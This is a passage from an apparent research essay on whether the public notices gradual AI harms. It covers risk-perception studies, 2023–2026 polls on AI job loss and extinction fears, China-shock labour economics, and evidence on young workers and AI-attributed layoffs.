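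The entry for delay is the least certain in the table. Hoes and Gilardi's participants treated job loss as a present problem, and a person who has just lost a job to AI would be unlikely to call the effect delayed. Researchers who ask about "AI and jobs" may get low scores for delay even if most of the job losses are still to come.

The scales also suit these harms badly because they are about death or injury. Respondents rate immediacy by when death or injury will occur, and severity by how likely a mishap is to be fatal. A permanent loss of human influence over the future would score near the bottom for severity if everyone survived. A better questionnaire would have respondents judge how many people the harm affects, how much they lose and whether they can get it back.

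### What the averages hide

If half of a sample rates AI 2 for dread and the other half rates it 6, the average is 4, a rating nobody gave. Respondents disagreed widely even in the early studies. In *Rating the Risks*, students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but members of another civic group, the Active Club, ranked it eighth.

Carbone and colleagues sorted their Italian workers into four groups. One saw digital hazards as serious but familiar, and another was relaxed about nearly everything. A third found the hazards both frightening and mysterious. The fourth was also fairly worried but did the least to protect itself online. The boundaries between the groups were blurred, with an average score of 0.10 on a measure of separation that approaches 1 for perfectly distinct groups. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also looks for groups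 of people with similar views, using American survey data on AI's risks and benefits.

It also matters whether researchers compare hazards or people. *Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) developed a questionnaire with 303 participants and found that its questions about jobs, inequality and human autonomy all measured one dimension of fear, so a person who fears one of these harms tends to fear the others. People could still fear some of the harms more than others on average, and the three could still be far apart on a map of hazards.

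The two dimensions are not fixed either. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, from 2,360 people on the nine scales. One main dimension, centred on dread, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more variance than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and being unknown were at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second.

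Studies of single risks have produced other patterns. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and for half of these, control and voluntariness formed a third factor. In *Credible Threat*, a study of the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, questions about how well people understood climate change grouped with those about dread and morality. Climate change is the closest of these risks to a slow AI harm, so it is doubtful that "unknown" would form a separate dimension for such harms.

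### Does familiarity make AI seem safer?

A hazard's position can change a lot over time. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions. In 2013 people still dreaded it, but it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on the unknown dimension. Pesticides and spray cans had also become less unknown, perhaps because governments had regulated them more tightly. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat these shifts as rough estimates because the two samples were small and came from different populations.

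*AGI imagined* predicts that AI will follow the same course, with people seeing less risk and allowing useful systems more autonomy as they get used to them and have good experiences with them. If the slow harms grew in the meantime, perceived risk would fall while actual risk rose.

Some survey evidence fits this prediction. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, surveyed 1,800 people about generative AI's effects on knowledge, including misinformation. Social media use and technical confidence were associated with lower perceived risk, and unfamiliarity with more fear. Seeing AI-generated political content made people more sensitive to the risks, especially if they knew little about AI. Barisione and colleagues suggest that confident users may underestimate the threat and inexperienced people may overestimate it. *Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?*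 likewise found less fear among heavier users. But people who fear AI may avoid it, which would produce the same pattern even if using AI did not reduce fear.

So far, evidence over time points the other way. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found that views of AI science had not improved, although more people had started using AI. Unintended consequences were the strongest concern. One year is short, and opinions of a scientific field are not ratings of a hazard, but a simple familiarity effect should have produced some improvement.

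Familiar activities can become more alarming. People rated American school and college football higher on both dread and the unknown in 2013 than in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that publicity about concussion made people realise how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of head injuries. Nearly everyone had known the game without knowing about this slow harm. Familiarity with AI assistants may likewise not reassure people permanently if researchers can show them what heavy use does to skills or judgement.

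Hussain and colleagues finished collecting their ratings in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so repeating their survey would show how AI's position has changed since. A new survey would need separate questions about the tool and about each harm. Someone who uses an assistant every day may call its risks "known" because the assistant is familiar, without knowing whether their skills have declined.

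## Opinion polls on AI job loss, misinformation and extinction

Most Americans expect AI to shrink the job market, which suggests that gradual harms do worry people. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% expected fewer. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs available", without specifying a time period.

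| Survey | Fewer jobs | Little or no difference | More jobs | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 64% | 14% | 5% | 16% |
| Pew, June 2026 | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 65% | 17% | 18% | – |

The two pollsters got different results for "more jobs", perhaps because Pew let people say they were not sure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, also found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

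People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general, so they can believe in a large, slow harm and still expect it to affect someone else. In a 2025 Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, 32% thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for them personally in the long run. The Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues showed the same gap.

Europeans also worry about AI's effect on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and want the public to demand regulation, but they also cite a European Commission survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots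 at work positively. In Britain, worry has been growing, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### The September 2026 polls on extinction and speed

In September 2026, after warnings about AI agents escaping human control, several pollsters asked Americans about more extreme dangers. Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Among respondents, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

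The figure of 73% depends on the question's wording. Someone can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. Growing concern since then may explain some of the difference from Quinnipiac's result. Far fewer people say extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct.

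Questions about speed give steadier results. AP-NORC, a research centre run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had offered "not sure" as an extra option, which 16% chose, but 63% still answered "too quickly". The unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

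Even so, results on similar questions can differ by several points within weeks. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. When it asked a slightly different question at the end of the month, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought so, so the overall figure was below 71%.

### What a middle answer does to the results

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Three of them show why:

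| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| Gallup, May: more harm, more good or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Pew, June: more concerned, more excited or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

A middle answer attracts people from both sides, but more from the positive side. The negative share is 16 points lower in the Gallup survey than in the Quinnipiac survey, and the positive share is 25 points lower. The questions and samples also differ, so the middle answer may not account for the whole difference. Still, surveys of people with much the same views can produce a ratio of negative to positive answers of five to one or of less than two to one.

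Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give badly wrong results. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Changes over time in its results are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, as long as the panel and the question stay much the same.

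In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, which fits the idea that people react to events. Concern did not fade as chatbots became familiar, though one would expect it to if people got used to AI the way they get used to unusual weather. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that attitudes improved for two years before the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

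### Comparing the harms within one poll

Because wording matters so much, the best way to compare harms is to ask the same people about each one in the same way. YouGov did this in an online survey of 2,177 American citizens about technology in general, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026. It found that 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, though only 14% were very concerned about that. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, asked about two of AI's nearer-term harms. It found that 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

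These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that slow harms worry people less than sudden ones, because extinction would be the most dramatic of the three harms but worries people least. People may find the other two more likely, or may already have seen examples of them.

Misinformation is also only part of epistemic degradation. A fake video has a maker and a date, and people can worry about it fooling their neighbours without doubting their own judgement. A decline in attention span is closer to a creeping harm, since it would happen without any particular event. In the same YouGov survey, 72% of people who had never worked in the technology industry were concerned about technology's effect on attention span, compared with 64% of those who had. This suggests that most people can worry about a gradual mental harm, at least when a pollster asks about it specifically.

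Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. People may react more strongly to human culprits, as in the experiments on blame, or they may think human misuse is more likely. Both options involve a culprit, so neither clearly fits someone mainly worried about firms and officials gradually handing over their decisions to AI.

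### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

Liberals and conservatives differ much more in their fear of extinction from AI than they did three years ago. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

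The gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI looks larger or smaller depending on which answers pollsters count. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll conducted on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", against 29% of Republicans. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) published in July, 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The second measure groups people who think AI is somewhat risky with those who are alarmed by it, so it can hide differences in how serious each party considers the risks.

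In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that by August 2026 confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Members of both parties had seen the same technology develop, so something else must have divided them. One possible cause is Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency between the two surveys and has opposed slowing AI down. If so, people judge danger partly by the views of politicians they trust or distrust, and a slow harm could become a partisan issue before it becomes visible.

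In the same survey, 48% of Americans who use AI every day were worried about it. Worry is evidently common among regular users, and not limited to the extreme cases of dependence that Sharma and colleagues described.

### Worry, priority and action

All these figures measure prompted concern, the worry people report when a survey names the issue. People can express this worry without giving anything up. A stricter test is whether they mention AI unprompted. Whether AI affects their vote and whether they do anything about it are stricter tests still.

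AI ranks much lower on these tests. In the five-country survey of June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That was more than a year before the warnings of autumn 2026, so its ranking may have risen since. In the early summer 2026 survey of American voters that Jain reported, only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Even voters who thought extinction likely rarely ranked AI among their top issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but did not rank AI as a top issue, leaving about 2% who did rank it. That is roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of other voters, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

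Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong. A voter can name only two issues and may put rent or medical bills first. Many may also doubt that any candidate would help, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. A voter who fears losing work to AI may choose "jobs" or "the economy" from the list instead of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that most people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure, not as a separate problem. A low rank for AI is therefore poor evidence that few people would base their vote on a harm it causes.

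Support for AI policies is higher than the priority figures suggest. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But people can approve of a rule without asking politicians for it. Jain expects the issue to stay theoretical for most voters until AI affects their own lives, and says opinion could then shift quickly.

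One respondent's remarks suggest why worry might not lead to action. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told The Associated Press that job loss was his main concern about AI, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He was unsure where AI would end up and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest the same. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If so, people may see the harm clearly without blaming anyone they could petition.

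Internet searches are a crude measure of what people do unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, through open letters and an international summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected to chatbots. Those stories had the event, agent and victim cues. Searching takes little effort, and the timing does not prove that the stories caused the rise, but no comparable rise had followed extinction warnings from famous scientists.

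### Which messages people found most compelling

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which AI risks might move people to act. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time, so each person saw each message about three times.

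This method is called maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from rating everything as very important, which an ordinary scale allows. A message scores zero if people choose it as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a disaster, but the test did not compare these explanations.

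The scores are relative, so they cannot show that extinction warnings persuade nobody. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, so one weak message can lower a whole theme's score. A very unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Participants also only chose messages on a screen and did not have to sign a petition or call a representative.

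The result still matters for creeping risks because job loss, a gradual harm, beat extinction, which is usually imagined as sudden. If slowness were the main obstacle to concern, extinction should have come out ahead. Whether people can picture a harm in their own lives seems to matter more. Losing a job is easy to picture, even though many of the jobs that AI affects may disappear because employers never hire for them.

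### Do warnings of catastrophe use up people's worry?

Weber suggested that worry about one risk can reduce worry about others, an idea known as the finite pool of worry. If this is right, alarming stories about extinction could make people less concerned about jobs, bias and misinformation, as critics of such stories have often complained.

Three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, directly tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. They assigned the 10,800 participants to news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or described benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

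This is good evidence against a small, fixed pool of worry about AI. There might still be a wider pool, in which extra worry about AI replaces worry about crime or prices. Reading a few headlines also differs from months of heavy coverage, which could tire people out. Over longer periods, the polls show no obvious trade-off either. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose between 2024 and 2026, and liberals became more afraid of extinction between 2023 and 2026. But both could have risen because AI was in the news more, and a proper test would follow the same people over time.

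Attention may be limited even if worry is not. A person can worry about ten things but list only two as top issues, and newspapers have limited front-page space. Extinction stories could therefore push job loss off the agenda without making anyone less worried about it. Similarly, the lawsuits and data-centre disputes probably will not make people less worried about slow harms, but they could take up the time and money of groups that might otherwise campaign on those harms.

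### The question pollsters seldom ask

Pollsters have often asked about jobs, misinformation and extinction, but seldom about gradual loss of agency. The eight in ten Americans who want AI kept "under human control" may have been thinking of a rogue machine, a chatbot that decides who gets a loan, or both. A respondent thinking of *Terminator*, the film Theusch mentioned, would give the same answer as one worried about officials who approve whatever the software recommends.

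The premise that people don't worry about gradual AI harms is therefore wrong for job loss, at least in the United States, and probably wrong for misinformation. This doesn't establish whether people worry the right amount. The premise is untested for loss of agency. A pollster could ask whether, ten years from now, people will make more, fewer or about the same number of important decisions for themselves, and how much any change would bother them. The pollster could mention AI to only half the sample, to test whether naming the technology produces the concern. If many people expected to make fewer decisions but did not mind, the finding would be very different from the one for jobs, where most people expect a loss and want the government to prevent it.

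## Labour-market evidence and mistaken explanations of job loss

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but people can notice that jobs are disappearing and still be wrong about the cause. They may have made this kind of mistake about American manufacturing. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%, while Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending to 4.6%. Factories were also automating during those years. In public discussion, people mostly blamed trade, but economists still disagree about how much of the job loss it caused.

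### How economists measured the China shock

Economists call the effect of these imports the China shock. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) measured it by comparing commuting zones, local areas that each form a single labour market. They split the growth in Chinese imports of each product among the zones according to where Americans had been making that product. A zone with 4% of the country's toy workers, for example, was assigned 4% of the growth in toy imports. To calculate a zone's exposure, they added up its assigned import growth across all products and divided the total by the number of workers in the zone. Two zones with the same number of factory workers could have very different exposure if one made toys and the other made goods that China barely exported.

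Imports might also have risen because American factories were failing for other reasons. To rule this out, Autor and colleagues used only the part of the import growth that they could predict from China's exports to other rich countries, since a badly run factory in Ohio would not affect how many Chinese toys Germans bought. The method is valid only if rising demand in rich countries was not the main cause of China's export boom.

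Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing employment fell by an extra 4.5% in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition, compared with a zone at the 25th. The share of people in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8%. Import competition explained about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

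In the affected regions, the increase in disability payments per person was more than thirty times the increase in payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Nearly all of the public cost of trade therefore fell outside that programme's budget.

The local damage from imports lasted until at least 2018, much longer than economists had expected. They had assumed that workers would move to other areas or industries, which would spread the loss across the country as slightly lower wages. Few people moved, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), which summarises a later paper by the same three economists. Imports levelled off around 2010, but the damage kept growing until 2013, the year *The China Syndrome* came out. By then, people in furniture and textile towns had been watching plants close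 for years.

### Places recovered and workers did not

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. By the end, the places most exposed to Chinese imports had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. But the people who had worked in their factories in 2000 were more likely to have stopped working or to have taken lower-paid work. They had also become less likely to find work in another area, the opposite of what economists had expected. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care. They went largely to people who had been too young to work when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and to immigrants taking their first American jobs.

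This recovery is compatible with the lasting damage reported in the earlier paper. The exposed places gained jobs but also kept more of their residents, so the share of people in work remained low.

The 2025 study also found that manufacturing employment shrank during the China shock largely because fewer young men without degrees started factory work. Departures of older workers mattered less, even though the China shock is known for plant closures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly trace the AI employment gap mainly to reduced hiring.

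### How many jobs did imports destroy?

Comparing places cannot give the total effect of imports on a country's jobs without further assumptions. Suppose one town loses 1,500 jobs to imports and another is unaffected. The difference between the changes in the two towns is 1,500 jobs. It is also 1,500 if the first town loses 500 jobs and the second gains 1,000 because its factories can buy cheaper Chinese parts. But the country loses 1,500 jobs in the first case and gains 500 in the second.

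AEI's *You Autor Know* (2025), an article from a free-market think tank, makes this objection to the economists' estimate that Chinese imports cost the United States 982,000 manufacturing jobs. It also lists studies that found smaller local effects. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel put the effect on manufacturing jobs 55% lower than the 2013 paper had. Bloom and others found an effect 58% smaller when they looked only at 1997 to 2007. In their data, job gains outside manufacturing outweighed the losses within the same zones. Exports to China also created some American jobs, and without Chinese competition, countries such as Vietnam might have sold Americans much the same goods.

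The estimates vary widely in both directions. A 2016 paper by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two others used a different measure of exposure and found a local effect nearly three times as large. The criticisms therefore leave the national total very uncertain. They weaken the finding about workers less, because new jobs in a town do not help a former machinist who never gets one. Autor and colleagues also estimate that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even on generous assumptions about how much people saved from cheaper goods.

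### Why trade gets more blame than automation

*(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports that, as of 2018, public discussion attributed the loss of manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. Whether this was a mistake depends partly on the period. The estimate of a quarter covers 1990 to 2007, but the same economists later attributed more than half of the decline between 2001 and 2019 to China. If their critics are right, the true share is much lower. Trade was probably a large cause, but not large enough to justify ignoring automation.

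Mutz also ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, that changed which cause people blamed for job losses. This affected their opinions in important ways, so a wrong explanation can do harm even when everyone agrees that the jobs have gone.

In *Misattributed blame*, the political scientist Nicole Wu used a survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to favour limits on immigration. This held even after Wu accounted for the usual explanations of these views. Wu concludes that people cannot always identify the source of their economic anxiety. This is plausible, but a firm can often automate a routine factory job or move it abroad, so some of these workers may have been right to fear trade as well.

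People might also know about automation and still prefer to restrict trade. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient, are willing to restrict imports but hesitate to restrict industries in which their country leads, such as high-tech automation.

In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) tested whether the cause of a layoff changes the policy people want. Participants in online surveys considered layoffs caused by technological change, a shift in demand, bad management or one of three kinds of international outsourcing. They chose between no government action, financial help and trade protection. Layoffs sharply increased support for government action, and most of the increase was in support for trade protection. Outsourcing raised demand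 for protection more than the other causes did, especially when the jobs went to a developing country.

Bad management was the only cause of layoffs that made people want more financial help for the workers. New technology did not have this effect, even though tariffs are no obvious remedy for either cause. This fits the idea that people respond more strongly when they can see who caused the harm, here the firm's managers, although bad management may also make the workers seem more deserving. Di Tella and Rodrik did not offer the option of restricting the technology, so their results cannot show whether people would have wanted limits on automation.

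Opinions also changed easily. After considering a trade-related layoff, Hillary Clinton's supporters became as protectionist as Donald Trump's supporters had been at the start. Politicians and newspapers that explain why a layoff happened may therefore strongly influence the remedy people ask for.

### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Workers may also react differently to losing their jobs depending on what replaces them. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people tend to prefer that other workers be replaced by humans rather than robots. When they imagine losing their own job, they tend to prefer being replaced by a robot.

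Being replaced by another person hurts people's self-worth more than being replaced by a robot, because they compare themselves with the person who replaces them. But they see a robot as a greater threat to their economic future. Rotterdam School of Management says this is because people expect a robot's advantage to be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete. According to the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs thought it conceivable that employee representatives would respond more weakly to automation than to outsourcing, but the study did not test this.

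The experiments predate ChatGPT. An AI system that writes reports and answers customers politely may feel more like a human rival than a factory robot does, and losing a job to it might hurt more.

### Young workers and AI since 2022

So far, AI has not caused job losses on the scale of the China shock. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has the same limitation as the gaps between commuting zones. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a nurse widens the gap in two ways, by leaving the exposed group smaller and making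 the less exposed group larger.

Some features of the data do point to AI. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to assist their own work. The gap also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked.

In firms with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points once the economists account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting graduate jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

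Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. One of their comparisons uses records from 21 states and runs from the year to September 2022 until the end of 2025. Employment changed roughly as follows; the figure for older workers in other industries follows from the rest of their results:

| Age | Industries most exposed to AI | Other industries |
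|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Relative to other industries, employment in the exposed industries fell by 20% for young workers and 5% for older workers. Young workers' relative employment was therefore about 16% lower than if it had also fallen by 5% (0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84). A household survey gives a decline of 12%, but averaging the same data differently reduces this to 2%.

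Meng and Chen then applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. They found relative declines of 15% to 18%, though generative AI did not yet exist. Young people in these industries evidently do badly in some downturns anyway, so something other than AI could have caused the recent decline. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas this time their employment seems to have grown slightly. That growth is too uncertain to show whether AI is responsible.

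Denmark offers a more direct test because Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use there to official employment records. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. An earlier summary, *Large language models small labor market effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs. Employers had reorganised tasks, and some AI users had moved into better-paid occupations. These results are strong evidence against large early effects in Denmark, but they only run to late 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

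National job figures are too broad to settle whether AI is causing job losses. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). AI could have contributed to the weak hiring, but so could many other things, and one month's figure may be noise.

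### When employers say that AI is the reason

Employers increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts these announcements every month. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Companies attributed 28% of the cuts to AI. Consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

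Between January and November 2026, AI accounted for 142,393 announced job cuts, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's figures. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025.

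The number of job cuts attributed to AI in November was more than 16 times the number in October. The monthly count mostly reflects when a few large companies make announcements, since AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month. Some of the cuts may be years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

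The count relies on employers' explanations, which they have reasons to distort. A chief executive may find it easier to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are falling. Another may not mention AI for fear of angering customers. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, reports advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan must name the work that AI changes. That would be a useful test, since a firm that cannot name the work probably has another reason for the cuts.

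Overlooking job losses that AI caused is a harder mistake to catch than blaming AI for losses it didn't cause. A firm with 100 junior staff might lose a fifth of them each year and, because of AI, hire ten replacements a year instead of twenty. After three years it would have about 76 juniors without having laid anyone off. Another firm might lay off 24 people because it lost a major customer, but say that AI was the reason.

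| | Jobs lost because of AI | Layoffs attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| First firm | 24 | 0 |
| Second firm | 0 | 24 |

The total happens to be right, but both explanations are wrong. A retraining scheme for people laid off because of AI would help the second firm's staff but miss the graduates the first firm never hired. In practice, the two errors may differ in size. In the payroll records, separations (people leaving or losing jobs) fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoff announcements probably miss most of any effect AI is having on them. Some of those graduates will also blame AI for rejections it didn't cause, because firms have been hiring fewer people in general.

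### Where the comparison with China breaks down

The China shock hit particular towns, which made the damage both worse and easier to see. When a plant closed, house prices and tax revenues fell too, so people who had never worked there also suffered. Job losses from AI may be spread over many cities and occupations. If an accounting firm in a large city takes on four trainees instead of eight, the graduates it turns away can apply to other employers, and the city does not lose its tax base.

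Job losses would also be harder to measure if they were widely spread. Autor and colleagues measured the effects of the China shock by comparing places, but if AI reduced employment equally everywhere, that comparison would show no effect, however large the total loss. Comparing occupations avoids the problem only while some occupations remain largely unaffected.

It is too early to be sure that AI job losses will be diffuse, since one large employer can concentrate them in one place. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more announced job cuts than any other state in November, and California accounts for a fifth of this year's total. These figures show that layoffs can cluster, but they include cuts made for any reason and so are not evidence that AI-related losses do.

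People could also blame foreigners for job losses from trade. The companies that sell AI to American employers are mostly American, and if Chaudoin and Mangini are right, economic nationalists will hesitate to restrict an industry in which their country leads. Yet about two-thirds of Americans already say in polls that AI is moving too fast, so people evidently don't need a foreign culprit to be concerned. A foreign culprit may matter more for the choice of remedy, because voters are familiar with tariffs as a response to Chinese furniture but have no equally familiar response to a firm that uses American software and hires fewer trainees.

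The comparison with the China shock is most useful as a warning against assuming that workers will adjust quickly. Even for this purpose it has limits, because the China shock hit established factory workers hardest, often those without degrees. Young people starting their careers did much of the adapting by taking jobs in growing services. With AI, it seems to be young people who are losing opportunities instead. They may find other work more easily than a 50-year-old machinist could, but only if enough other occupations keep hiring beginners.

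## The disputed evidence on social media harm

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Social media spread over roughly the same years. Courts and governments have begun to treat the platforms as partly to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do.

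### Surveys, a natural experiment and paid breaks

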